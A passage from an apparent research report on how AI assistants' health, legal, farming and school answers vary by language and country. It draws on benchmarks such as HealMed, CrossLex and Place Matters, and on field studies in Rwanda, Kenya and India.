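| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commercial | 86 | 82 | 73 |
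| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 71 | 61 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 77 | 45 | 26 |
| MedGemma 27B | Open-weight, medical | 77 | 61 | 41 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | Open-weight, medical | 81 | 57 | 44 |

The five commercial models that *HealMed* covers were the most accurate, and their scores varied least across languages. Their average in the three languages with the least text (Swahili, Zulu and Thai) was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their average in the other six. Including Thai narrows that gap, because models do about as well in Thai as in Japanese. In Zulu, the commercial models scored 6 to 13 points lower than in English, which is close to the ten-point difference assumed in the fever example. With 600 questions, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so GPT-5.4's small deficit in Swahili may not reflect a real difference.

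The loss from the answer gap thus depends heavily on which model a person's assistant runs on. A leading commercial assistant gives someone asking in Swahili medical knowledge close to what an English speaker gets, but a clinic's chatbot may not if the clinic chose an open-weight model because it is cheap or works offline. The choice among open-weight models also matters. In *HealMed*, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but Qwen's deficit in the three languages with the least text was nearly three times as large as Gemma's.

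Some of the lowest scores may not reflect medical knowledge. On one Zulu exam, Qwen2.5 was right 9% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it probably often failed to return a valid answer letter. Such a reply would not help a user, but the user would be more likely to notice the problem than with a valid but wrong answer.

Extra medical training alone does not reliably improve a model's answers across languages. In *HealMed*, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, beat the original by 6 points in English but trailed it by 9 in Zulu. Yang and colleagues found that MedGemma did better than Gemma in all 12 languages they tested, including Zulu. They used many more questions, so their result deserves more weight for this pair of models. However, they also found that some medical models did much worse than the general models they came from. Medical training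 in the languages themselves helped more reliably. It raised the average score of a small version of MedGemma from 42% to 57%, with especially notable gains in the African languages.

### What the translation and the marker add

*HealMed* also shows how much the translation of a test can affect a measured gap. Chen, Gao and colleagues ran the same models on the original machine translations and on the versions corrected by experts. After allowing for random variation in English, the corrections moved scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, upwards on some sets of questions and downwards on others. The shift in Thai is nearly as large as Thai's whole deficit. Yet the experts had rated the machine translations at more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, and in Zulu they changed only about 1% of the words.

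Most other tests have had no such check. Garg and Fetzer relied on GPT-4o-mini to translate from English and back again, then used software to confirm that the two English versions were close in meaning. That would catch a badly garbled claim but not a phrase that no Persian speaker would use. Yang and colleagues had experts check only samples of their translations.

Exam questions also differ from what people ask an assistant, because they supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. A worried parent has to decide what to mention and gets advice in free text. *HealMed* therefore includes 400 open questions, some of them sent by members of the public to the US National Library of Medicine. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the replies of ten models from 1 to 5. The share scoring below 3 was 10% in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. The eight open-weight models account for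 the decline. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the languages with more text and 4.35 in those with less.

That encouraging result depends on GPT-5.5's marking. When medical experts marked a sample of the same replies, their scores were close to GPT-5.5's in Thai but 0.76 points higher in Japanese. The two sets of Japanese marks barely agreed (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The team made no such comparison in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.5 also tended to give higher scores to the uncorrected machine translations, perhaps because it favours literal wording.

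### Doctors as markers

Human markers avoid that problem but can read far fewer answers. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared English and French prompts on 180 short case descriptions from 16 medical specialties. Two physicians marked each answer out of 18, with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning. The cases were originally in French, so any awkwardness from translation should have lowered the English scores.

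Four of the five models still did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points. The difference for the fifth, OpenAI's o3, was 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. But o3's median score was a perfect 18 in both languages, so these cases may have been too easy to reveal a gap.

Only Llama 3.1 405B gave significantly less accurate final diagnoses in French, by 0.11 points out of 3. Three models omitted other plausible diagnoses more often in French. That may not matter to a doctor who already has the alternatives in mind, but a patient could fail to learn of a condition that needs prompt care. The physicians could see which language they were marking, and their marks agreed only moderately. There is also far more text in French than in most languages, so a small gap in French does not mean the gap is small in Hausa.

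### Where English has no clear advantage

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on two multilingual benchmarks and found that they did not consistently score highest in English. They did worse in several languages with less available text, especially on questions about spatial anatomy or culturally specific terms, but the ranking of languages depended on the benchmark.

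XMedBench takes its questions from local sources in four languages and uses translated questions for Hindi and Arabic. Its English and Chinese scores therefore come from different questions, and the English ones may have been harder. The result is a reason not to assume that models always score highest in English, but it is weak evidence that they know more medicine in another language. Small samples can also make a model score higher in another language than in English. On one set of 75 exam questions in *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 scored 97% in Swahili and 92% in English, a difference of four questions.

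Translation tests provide stronger evidence that quality is nearly equal across languages. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four leading models translate 22 patient documents from English into eight languages and back. Software then scored how closely the meaning matched the original, from 0 to 1. Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Spanish 0.954 and Tagalog 0.950. The results barely changed when a different model translated the text back into English, so the models were not simply undoing their own mistakes.

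No bilingual reader checked these translations for clinical errors, and a sentence can score high on similarity even if it drops a "not" or adds a zero. The translations into Tagalog and Haitian Creole also matched professional versions less closely than those into languages with more text available. Anyaegbuna and colleagues caution that failing to detect a difference does not prove equivalence. Still, translating a leaflet that doctors have approved is easier than composing advice, and may be a safer use of AI where its advice is unreliable.

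### Which errors could do harm

As in the fever example, a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. *HerHealthEval* (2026) counts missed dangers separately for questions about women's health in English, French and Arabic. Before extra training, the model it examined labelled 72% of the English cases that called for a doctor as routine, compared with 63% in French and 64% in Arabic. Training in all three languages left the English figure almost unchanged but raised the French and Arabic figures to 99%, or about 173 of 174 cases.

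The same training made the model look more reliable in French, where the consistency of its risk judgements rose from 54% to 98% because it now classified nearly everything as routine. Further training aimed at missed risks cut the miss rate to between 56% and 59% in each language, which is still far too high for anyone to rely on the model. It also almost never identified cases where it needed more information.

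*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compares a leading model with models small enough to run locally, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak. Raters judged 5% of the local models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful, although a second review lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. The raters found no harmful answers from the leading model in either language.

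The local models failed in different ways. A small version of MedGemma returned nothing for most Hausa questions, while Llama 3.1 8B answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. A user who gets a blank reply loses time but then turns to the source of advice she would otherwise have used, whereas one who gets fluent, harmful advice in Hausa may not look elsewhere. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore cause very different losses.

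Omissions are hard for a user to notice. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* tested models on clinical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. In a task about intensive-care patients, the models picked up 100% of the relevant measurements in the best condition and 48.5% in the worst. The models' confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. Translating the input into a language the models handled better, then translating the answer back, consistently restored performance.

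In the same study, physicians reviewed 150 records that AI wrote from 50 medical conversations. They edited almost all of them, and the records that went through Thai needed more correction (59%) than those that went through English (51%).

Dose errors are the largest gap in these tests. *HealMed* scores safety, terminology and completeness but has no separate score for doses. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025), which compared answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese and found discrepancies, including in numerical accuracy. A wrong dose can matter more than several clumsy sentences, but current scores don't measure how often this happens in Swahili or Zulu. *Clinic* (2025) extends testing to 18 tasks in 15 languages, including safety and privacy, but doesn't count errors by the harm they would cause.

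### Should every language get the same answer?

Marking answers in all languages against one answer key treats any difference between them as an error. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe two views in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. One is that medical facts don't depend on language, so a patient who asks in Hindi should get the same answer as one who asks in English. The other is that good advice depends partly on local guidelines, treatments and ideas about illness.

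Guidelines differ even between rich countries. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, US doctors combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses about fifty variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Graders who use a single answer key can also mark good local advice wrong. Bui and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a chatbot for women in India lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and because its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

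Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 in medicine, 121 researchers in language technology and 57 anthropologists. Respondents chose between giving the same answer whatever the language of the question and giving an answer that reflects the medical approaches of the culture associated with that language. Only 19% of anthropologists chose the same answer for everyone, compared with 61% of the language technology researchers and 54% of the medical professionals. Among medical professionals, support for the same answer was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States.

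The forced choice ties culture to language, which may make the disagreement look deeper than it is. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish might come from Madrid or from rural Oaxaca. A mother in Kigali should get the same advice about malaria tests in Kinyarwanda and in English, because she uses the same clinic either way. If she moved to Boston, the advice should change even if she still asked in Kinyarwanda. On this view, answers should adapt to where a person lives and what she tells the assistant about herself, while the biology and the safe dose range stay the same. Her beliefs and preferred way of talking about illness may still justify a different explanation.

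Current models don't adapt their answers much when only the language of the question changes. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-weight models' answers with Wikipedia articles in English, German, Turkish, Chinese and Italian. The answers followed the English articles more closely even when the questions were in another language. Giving the models excerpts from the local-language article brought their answers closer to it. A model can therefore score well on consistency across languages by giving everyone an answer drawn from English sources, even if that answer is wrong for some of them.

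A single answer key can thus make the answer gap look too large, when it penalises sound local advice, or too small, when it rewards foreign advice that a patient can't use. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions with one right answer everywhere from those whose answer should vary. They also found no study of whether users fare better with consistent or adapted answers. The Indian study, for instance, examined how the benchmark marked the chatbot's replies, but not what happened to the women who received them.

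## Tests of legal, farming and school answers that depend on the country

In law, farming and schooling, the correct answer depends on the jurisdiction, the soil and season, or the syllabus. The time limit for challenging an eviction, for example, differs between Kigali and Boston, while the safe dose of a fever medicine for a child of a given weight is much the same in both. An English answer that is correct in one country can therefore be wrong for a Swahili speaker in another, even if it is translated perfectly.

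*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares how three legal systems treat a 16-year-old's purchase of a paid online membership. In China, the contract may stand only if the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a parent's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. A German parent who reads the Californian answer may think the contract binds the family until the child cancels it, when the parent could refuse to approve it.

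### How well models know each place's law

The accuracy of legal answers differs even among rich English-speaking cities. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from Reddit posts seeking legal help, removed clues to their location, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer, cite a law and summarise it, and two lawyers checked the summaries against the legal text. The models misstated the law in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. About half of the Los Angeles errors were major, compared with three quarters of the Sydney errors.

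Some of the minor errors would not have harmed anyone. For example, one answer gave a Los Angeles tenant the correct deadline of 21 days for the landlord to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection of the law.

All the questions were in English, so language can't explain the differences. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on more text about the law of larger jurisdictions. California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. The Sydney answers fit this explanation. Models misstated the law in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, and in all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy act. If this explanation is right, answers about the law of a small, poor country should be even worse, but the study didn't include one.

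Newer models do much better when the question names the country, at least on multiple-choice tests. The *CrossLex* questions cover 55 legal issues, from contracts to family law, in China, California and Germany. In the simplest task, the question names one of these places. In the hardest, the model must match each place to the right conclusion from a list. The last column shows how closely the laws and cases a model cites in the simplest task match the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

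| Model | Correct when the question names the place (%) | All three places matched correctly (%) | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 46 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 97.8 | 62.7 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight, small) | 80.5 | 12.1 | 50 |

Most people ask about one country at a time, so the first column is closer to what users would experience if they say where they live. But it probably overstates how well the models do. *CrossLex* kept a question only if three other models had agreed on the answer and cited suitable authorities, which probably removed many of the hardest questions before lawyers reviewed the rest. Multiple choice can also make a test too easy. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that models can answer such law exams from the options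 alone.

Smaller models' accuracy varied much more across countries. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 95% of questions about Chinese law, 90% about Californian law and 57% about German law. It did worst on German law even though Germany is rich and has a great deal of legal text online, so a legal-aid group in a poorer country that picks a small model to save money can't assume the model knows local law.

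### Foreign rules, missed deadlines and invented cases

People often leave out the country, so the model has to assume one, ask, or answer in general terms. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. With no further instructions, the four American models used US rules in 29% of their English answers. About 70% of the answers compared several countries or stayed general. These answers are less likely to mislead a worker in Nairobi, but they don't tell her what she can claim.

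When the instructions required a single answer, the seven models used US rules in 75% of English answers and Chinese rules in 53% of Chinese ones. The three Chinese models also favoured US rules in English, so the language of the question mattered more than where the model came from. Inferring the country from the language helps someone who asks in Chinese from Shanghai but can mislead someone who asks in Chinese from Berlin. The US default also disadvantages English speakers in Kenya, India and Nigeria. A phone or text-message service that requires short replies might also lead a model to assume one country, but its developer can prevent this by stating the country in the standing instructions.

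The problem is less common in everyday use because many questions don't depend on the country. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put real English queries on subjects such as health, money and law to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1. When the query gave no location, about 9% of answers assumed American laws, institutions or norms. With web search, the share rose to 13% overall, although it fell for Gemini. An AI judge marked the answers. In a check covering several kinds of failure, it missed about a quarter of the failures that human markers found, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

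AI advice that applies another country's rules often gets deadlines wrong too. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice based on US tax rules, and a warning in a guide to British employment disputes that chatbots apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. These are anecdotes and give no error rates, but a worker who misses a deadline may lose the right to bring a strong case.

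Models also invent legal authorities, and they seem to do so far more often with court cases than with statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities cited in essays by models including o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. About 67% of mentions of precedents were false, compared with 15% of mentions of laws. In *Place Matters*, where nearly all the citations were to statutes and regulations, only 0.5% of answers named a law that didn't exist. The risk is therefore probably greater in countries whose courts rely heavily on precedent, including many former British colonies.

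### Legal assistants where lawyers are scarce

Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people, or roughly one for every 4,000. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) collected questions in Bengali from a Facebook group where lawyers answer the public, and put them to four models. They told each model to answer as a Bangladeshi legal expert in no more than five sentences. Practising lawyers marked the replies to 50 questions without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 4.25 out of 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.96, DeepSeek R1 3.55 and Llama 3 70B 3.38.

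These marks suggest that even small commercial models from 2025 could give useful legal information in Bengali, but the team left out questions with heavy dialect or several problems at once, which are harder to answer. Aftahee and colleagues also report invented case citations, wrong procedures and potentially harmful advice, but don't say how often they found them. An average of 4.25 could therefore include a few disastrous answers. The lawyers also didn't mark answers to the same questions in English, so the study measures quality in Bengali but not the answer gap.

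One way to reduce such errors is retrieval, in which software searches trusted documents and gives the model relevant extracts along with the question. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) describes a prototype that draws on a digital archive of Nepali case law. It answered 92% of questions, and human markers judged 84% truthful. By a separate measure, the retrieved documents supported only 74%. Some answers may therefore have been true but unsupported by the retrieved cases, which would make them hard for users to check.

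*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared advice for a client with a consumer complaint. GPT-4's advice scored highest on all three criteria, and Gemini and ChatGPT 3.5 did worst among the models. Those models are now old, and a single scenario is weak evidence about which one to trust in a different case, such as a land dispute.

None of these studies followed users to find out whether they won a case, kept a home or got money back. A pilot in Uganda may come closer. *Testing an AI-Powered Consumer Protection Tool to Improve Redress*, from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that runs field trials, describes WakiliBot, a legal assistant for people who have lost money to fraud or unauthorised fees on digital payment services. IPA says that caseworkers had already helped Ugandans resolve more of these complaints but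 cost too much to provide on a large scale, and that there is still a lack of evidence on whether AI tools work in law. The pilot will compare WakiliBot's answers with standards that lawyers have set, and its cost with that of human legal aid. It starts with 100 to 150 users and may grow to 10,000. Results are due in 2027, before any full study of WakiliBot's effects on users.

### When to plant beans in Embu

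The rains are late in Embu County, Kenya, and a bean farmer phones an advice service to ask in Swahili when to plant. Software transcribes her question and translates it into English. The system identifies it as a question about beans that depends on the weather, requests a forecast, and searches its documents for Kenyan planting calendars. A language model uses the forecast and the calendars to write an answer, which other software translates into Swahili and reads aloud, ideally five to eight seconds after she stops speaking. Good advice for a bean farmer elsewhere would be little use to her in any language, because the answer depends on this year's rain in Embu.

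Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, use this example to explain five services that teams built for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funds. One is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green and its partners. Most of the teams gave their systems between a few dozen and more than a hundred sources, such as manuals from research institutes, and had to check the sources by hand. The best and most recent farming information is usually available only in English, and translating it doesn't help if the information leaves out the crops that local farmers grow.

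Errors can enter before a question reaches the model. Hindi speakers may pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*, which the software transcribed as *machchharon* and translated as "mosquitoes". The system then searched for the wrong subject and gave an irrelevant reply. People also spell the Hindi word for paddy as *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation systems sometimes translated it as "money". These mistakes occurred even though Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. A general test of Hindi might miss them, because few people outside farming talk much about paddy.

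Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, from more than 500 farmers. They used part of it to train the best Gikuyu speech recogniser available at the time, but much of the meaning was lost when translation software processed its transcripts. Gikuyu writers put a mark over some vowels, and the translation software was sensitive to which form of the mark the transcripts used, although native speakers could still understand the text. Speech recognition and translation tools that score well separately may therefore work poorly together.

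Agronomists in Kenya and India prepared 114 questions in English, drawing partly on nearly 29,000 questions that farmers had asked the five services. They wrote a reference answer to each and then rated several models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between the models.

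This shows that the models had sound general knowledge of farming, but the agronomists tested them in written English, without the speech and translation software that a real service uses. Collis and colleagues therefore give no error rate for farmers who ask by voice in Hindi or Swahili, and they don't report errors by crop. Digital Green has since built a larger test set for Farmer.Chat, which had 5,000 checked questions and answers for Bihar, in English and Hindi, by April 2025. Marking a model's replies to both versions would directly measure the answer gap between the two languages.

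The agronomists also found it hard to write questions with a single correct answer. Whether a farmer should apply fertiliser depends on what grew in the field last year, how much she has already used, what the shop sells and which subsidies she can get. A model that gives the textbook answer may score well even when farmers can't follow its advice.

A survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP services suggests that this happens often. Farmers liked the services and recommended them more readily than most digital farm services. But half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said they couldn't find or afford what it required. About a third of all users found the information hard to understand, and less educated farmers were more likely to say so. Since 30% of the sample had some higher education, the share who struggle to understand it may be larger among farmers in general. Poor local fit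 can therefore keep farmers from following good advice. Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the services improve harvests, which Collis and colleagues leave for future field trials to test.

### School exams and syllabuses

A pupil in Lagos who asks what a trapezium is should learn that it has a pair of parallel sides. In the United States that shape is called a trapezoid, and "trapezium" has traditionally meant a four-sided figure with no parallel sides. A pupil in Lagos who gave the American definition would lose a mark, even though pupils in both countries ask in English. The expected answer also varies by country for history periods, spelling, units and the method a pupil must show in long division.

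Translated American tests can't detect such mistakes. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues instead built INCLUDE, a 2024 benchmark, from local exam questions in 44 languages. It tests local knowledge directly, but a model may score lower in Bengali than in French because the Bengali exam was harder. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by asking the same local questions in two languages.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, the same set of more than 750 questions in six languages. The questions covered the customs and everyday life of 29 regions. The model's accuracy on questions about a given country varied with the language. Adding random characters to the questions lowered the scores, but changing which characters were added made almost no difference, so the variation between languages was probably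 not just a reaction to unfamiliar text.

These tests cover facts about a place, but pupils also have to show their reasoning in the form that examiners expect. A high multiple-choice score doesn't show that a model can teach this. Aftahee and colleagues describe a test on India's public law exams, in which leading models beat the usual pass marks for humans on multiple-choice papers but fell short on long answers, especially in procedure and citation. A school assistant could have the same weakness, and a pupil who copied its working would lose marks even when the final answer was right. Finding out whether pupils learn more with such an assistant would require trials in schools.

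### Changing only the language or the user

Some researchers ask the same question and vary only the language or the information the model has about the user. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, none of which suggested a country. Five small or medium-sized open-weight models answered each one ten times in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and an AI judge scored the answers out of 5. Every model scored highest in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in the other three languages.

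The judge might have preferred English text, so the pair translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests their content was better.

The content also changed with the language. After Jain and Chopra had translated all the answers into English, the judge could usually identify the culture each one reflected, which generally matched the language of the question. This may improve local fit for someone who asks in Hindi, since most Hindi speakers live in India. It is less useful in Swahili, because the judge's category was just "African", and farmers in Kenya and Tanzania need different information on planting dates, prices and land law. Schlicht and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in health, where answers stayed close to English Wikipedia whatever the language. A model may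 include cultural details that match the language of a question and still rely on English sources for the substance.

Further training can change these results. Two of the five models, Magistral and Sarvam-m, are versions of the same French model. Sarvam-m, which an Indian company adapted for Indian users, did well in English and Hindi, while Magistral did well in English, Chinese and Portuguese. None of the five was a leading commercial model. In *HealMed*, the closest newer evidence, GPT-5.4's free-text health answers scored about as well in languages with little text as in others. The gap in general advice may therefore be smaller for people who use the best assistants, although *HealMed* tested only health questions.

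The evidence that answers get worse for non-native English speakers and people with little schooling comes from older models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance*, the MIT study that gave models short user biographies, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Ceron and colleagues, and Wang and Suresh, tested newer models without user biographies, so their results can't confirm or refute that finding. Their results do show that models from 2026 still change their answers with the language of the question and often assume an American user.

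A user outside the United States may therefore face a trade-off. If she says she lives in Kenya, the model is more likely to apply Kenyan law. If she also says she left school early and speaks English as a second language, a model like those in the MIT study might answer less accurately. Most of the MIT questions have the same answer everywhere, so the study can't show whether the benefit of naming the country would outweigh the harm. Until someone tests both effects together, it is probably safer to name the country and leave out details about schooling and first language.

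## AI health advice compared with local care

Whether an AI assistant's health advice improves on the care a person could otherwise get depends on how good that care is. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Even reaching a clinic often isn't enough. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

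### Care without AI

Researchers measure everyday care with standardised patients, local people trained to describe the same illness when they visit clinics. The researchers chose the illness, so they know the right diagnosis and treatment. The clinicians don't know they are being tested, so they behave as they usually do.

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) reports that clinicians in standardised-patient studies typically made the correct diagnosis less than half the time. In Nairobi, researchers saw clinicians mistake a heart attack for pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics instead of aspirin. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) covers the most studied condition, drawing on 3,086 standardised-patient visits in India, China, South Africa and Kenya.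 In India, tuberculosis care differed little between one of the richest cities and one of the poorest.

Many people in rural areas don't see a trained clinician. *Informal Providers*, a review of care in South Asia, cites a study in rural Madhya Pradesh, in central India, where 67% of health care providers had no medical qualification. Informal providers diagnosed tuberculosis correctly 93% of the time in the best-performing Indian states and 5% of the time in the worst. The same AI assistant could therefore give much better advice than informal providers in one state and worse advice than those in another.

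Clinicians also fail to act on what they know. In Kwan and colleagues' *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, standardised patients with symptoms of diabetes made 97 visits to clinics in rural China. Clinicians recognised diabetes in 80% of cases but gave fully correct treatment in only 34%. Of the 44 visits that ended with medication, 17 involved a harmful drug. An AI assistant can tell a clinician what to do, but it can't give her more time or a stronger reason to do it.

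Ordinary care may be worse than these figures suggest, because standardised patients are actors who describe their symptoms clearly, while many real patients give a confused account. But it could also be better, because each actor visits only once, and a clinician might correct a mistake when a real patient comes back.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers in two languages with those of local clinicians. The researchers asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical patients and say what they would want to ask a clinician. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Nurses rejected 1,534 that were inaudible or lacked essential details, leaving 5,609. Malaria and the care of mothers and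 newborns were among the most common subjects. Software transcribed and translated the recordings, and linguists corrected the results.

Fourteen general practitioners (GPs) with two to five years' experience and six senior nurses were paid to answer the questions. Five models also answered them: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model. Senior Rwandan doctors then scored the answers to a random sample of the questions. They gave each answer a mark out of 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. The team dropped the questions on which the markers couldn't agree, which left 506.

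Every model scored higher than the GPs and nurses. In English, Gemini averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Gemini's lead over the GPs averaged 0.83 points and was at least 0.38 on every criterion. The clinicians' scores also varied more by subject. Nurses averaged 4.08 on the care of mothers and newborns but 3.24 on family planning, while Gemini's averages were all between 4.32 and 4.63.

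The doctors marked 105 of the 506 questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers were unusable, but the other four models scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English and still outscored the clinicians. Gemini's lead over the GPs was more than five times this average loss. The loss is an estimate, because the doctors marked different questions in the two languages. It is also unclear how well DeepSeek performed, since the paper includes it in the Kinyarwanda scores but leaves it out of the cost analysis because it reportedly could not work in the language. A small loss is consistent with the results of translated medical exams, where leading commercial models scored nearly as high in Swahili as in English.

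An answer in Kinyarwanda took 1,173 tokens on average and cost $0.0044, compared with 905 tokens and $0.0035 in English. The GPs charged $5.43 per answer and the nurses $3.80, although consulting fees probably inflate those figures. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, or about 15 million a year in total, answers in Kinyarwanda would cost roughly $66,000 a year, including about $13,500 for the extra tokens. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having experts check the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate paid to the study's markers.

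In practice, the models would probably do worse than in this study. The health workers had attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case fully, and they recorded their questions somewhere quiet. Nurses had removed the worst fifth of the recordings, and linguists had corrected the transcripts before the models were given them. The study therefore didn't test the effect of the speech-recognition errors that have caused problems for farm advice services in Kenya and India. Each exchange was also a single question and answer, whereas a real case may require several.

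The markers also seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. GPs scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including everything important. Some of those omissions could matter to a patient, but a health worker treating a feverish child might find a short answer easier to use.

Other features of the design made the comparison harder for the models. The clinicians were simulating a telephone advice service that the health workers didn't have. In practice, a village health worker often relies on her own judgement, which is probably worse than the advice of a GP paid to think about the case. The clinicians' written answers also show what they know, and the studies with standardised patients suggest that they would do less than this in a busy clinic.

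### Doctors who consult a model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at LUMS, a Pakistani university, reports a randomized trial of whether doctors make better decisions with AI advice. The 58 doctors had all been trained to use language models, and each had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned some to use GPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources, and the rest to use only those sources. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after adjustment.

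An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the trial's 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The doctors in Pakistan may have gained more because of their training, or because they scored much lower without AI and had more room to improve. The trials also used different models, so they can't show which explanation is right.

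In both trials, the model alone outscored doctors who used it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan and by roughly 16 in Goh's trial. Doctors evidently rejected or overlooked some good advice. But this doesn't show that patients would be better off without the doctor, because the trials used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. In a clinic, somebody has to gather those facts by examining the patient and asking the right questions.

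*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, an observational study in Nigeria, found that reviewers preferred health workers' replies to patients when the workers had used ChatGPT. The study did not measure patients' outcomes.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, checks the patient's record as the clinical officer fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The tool's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can offer, so its advice fits local conditions better than a general assistant's.

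Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. They randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed records from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14). These figures imply that, without AI, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

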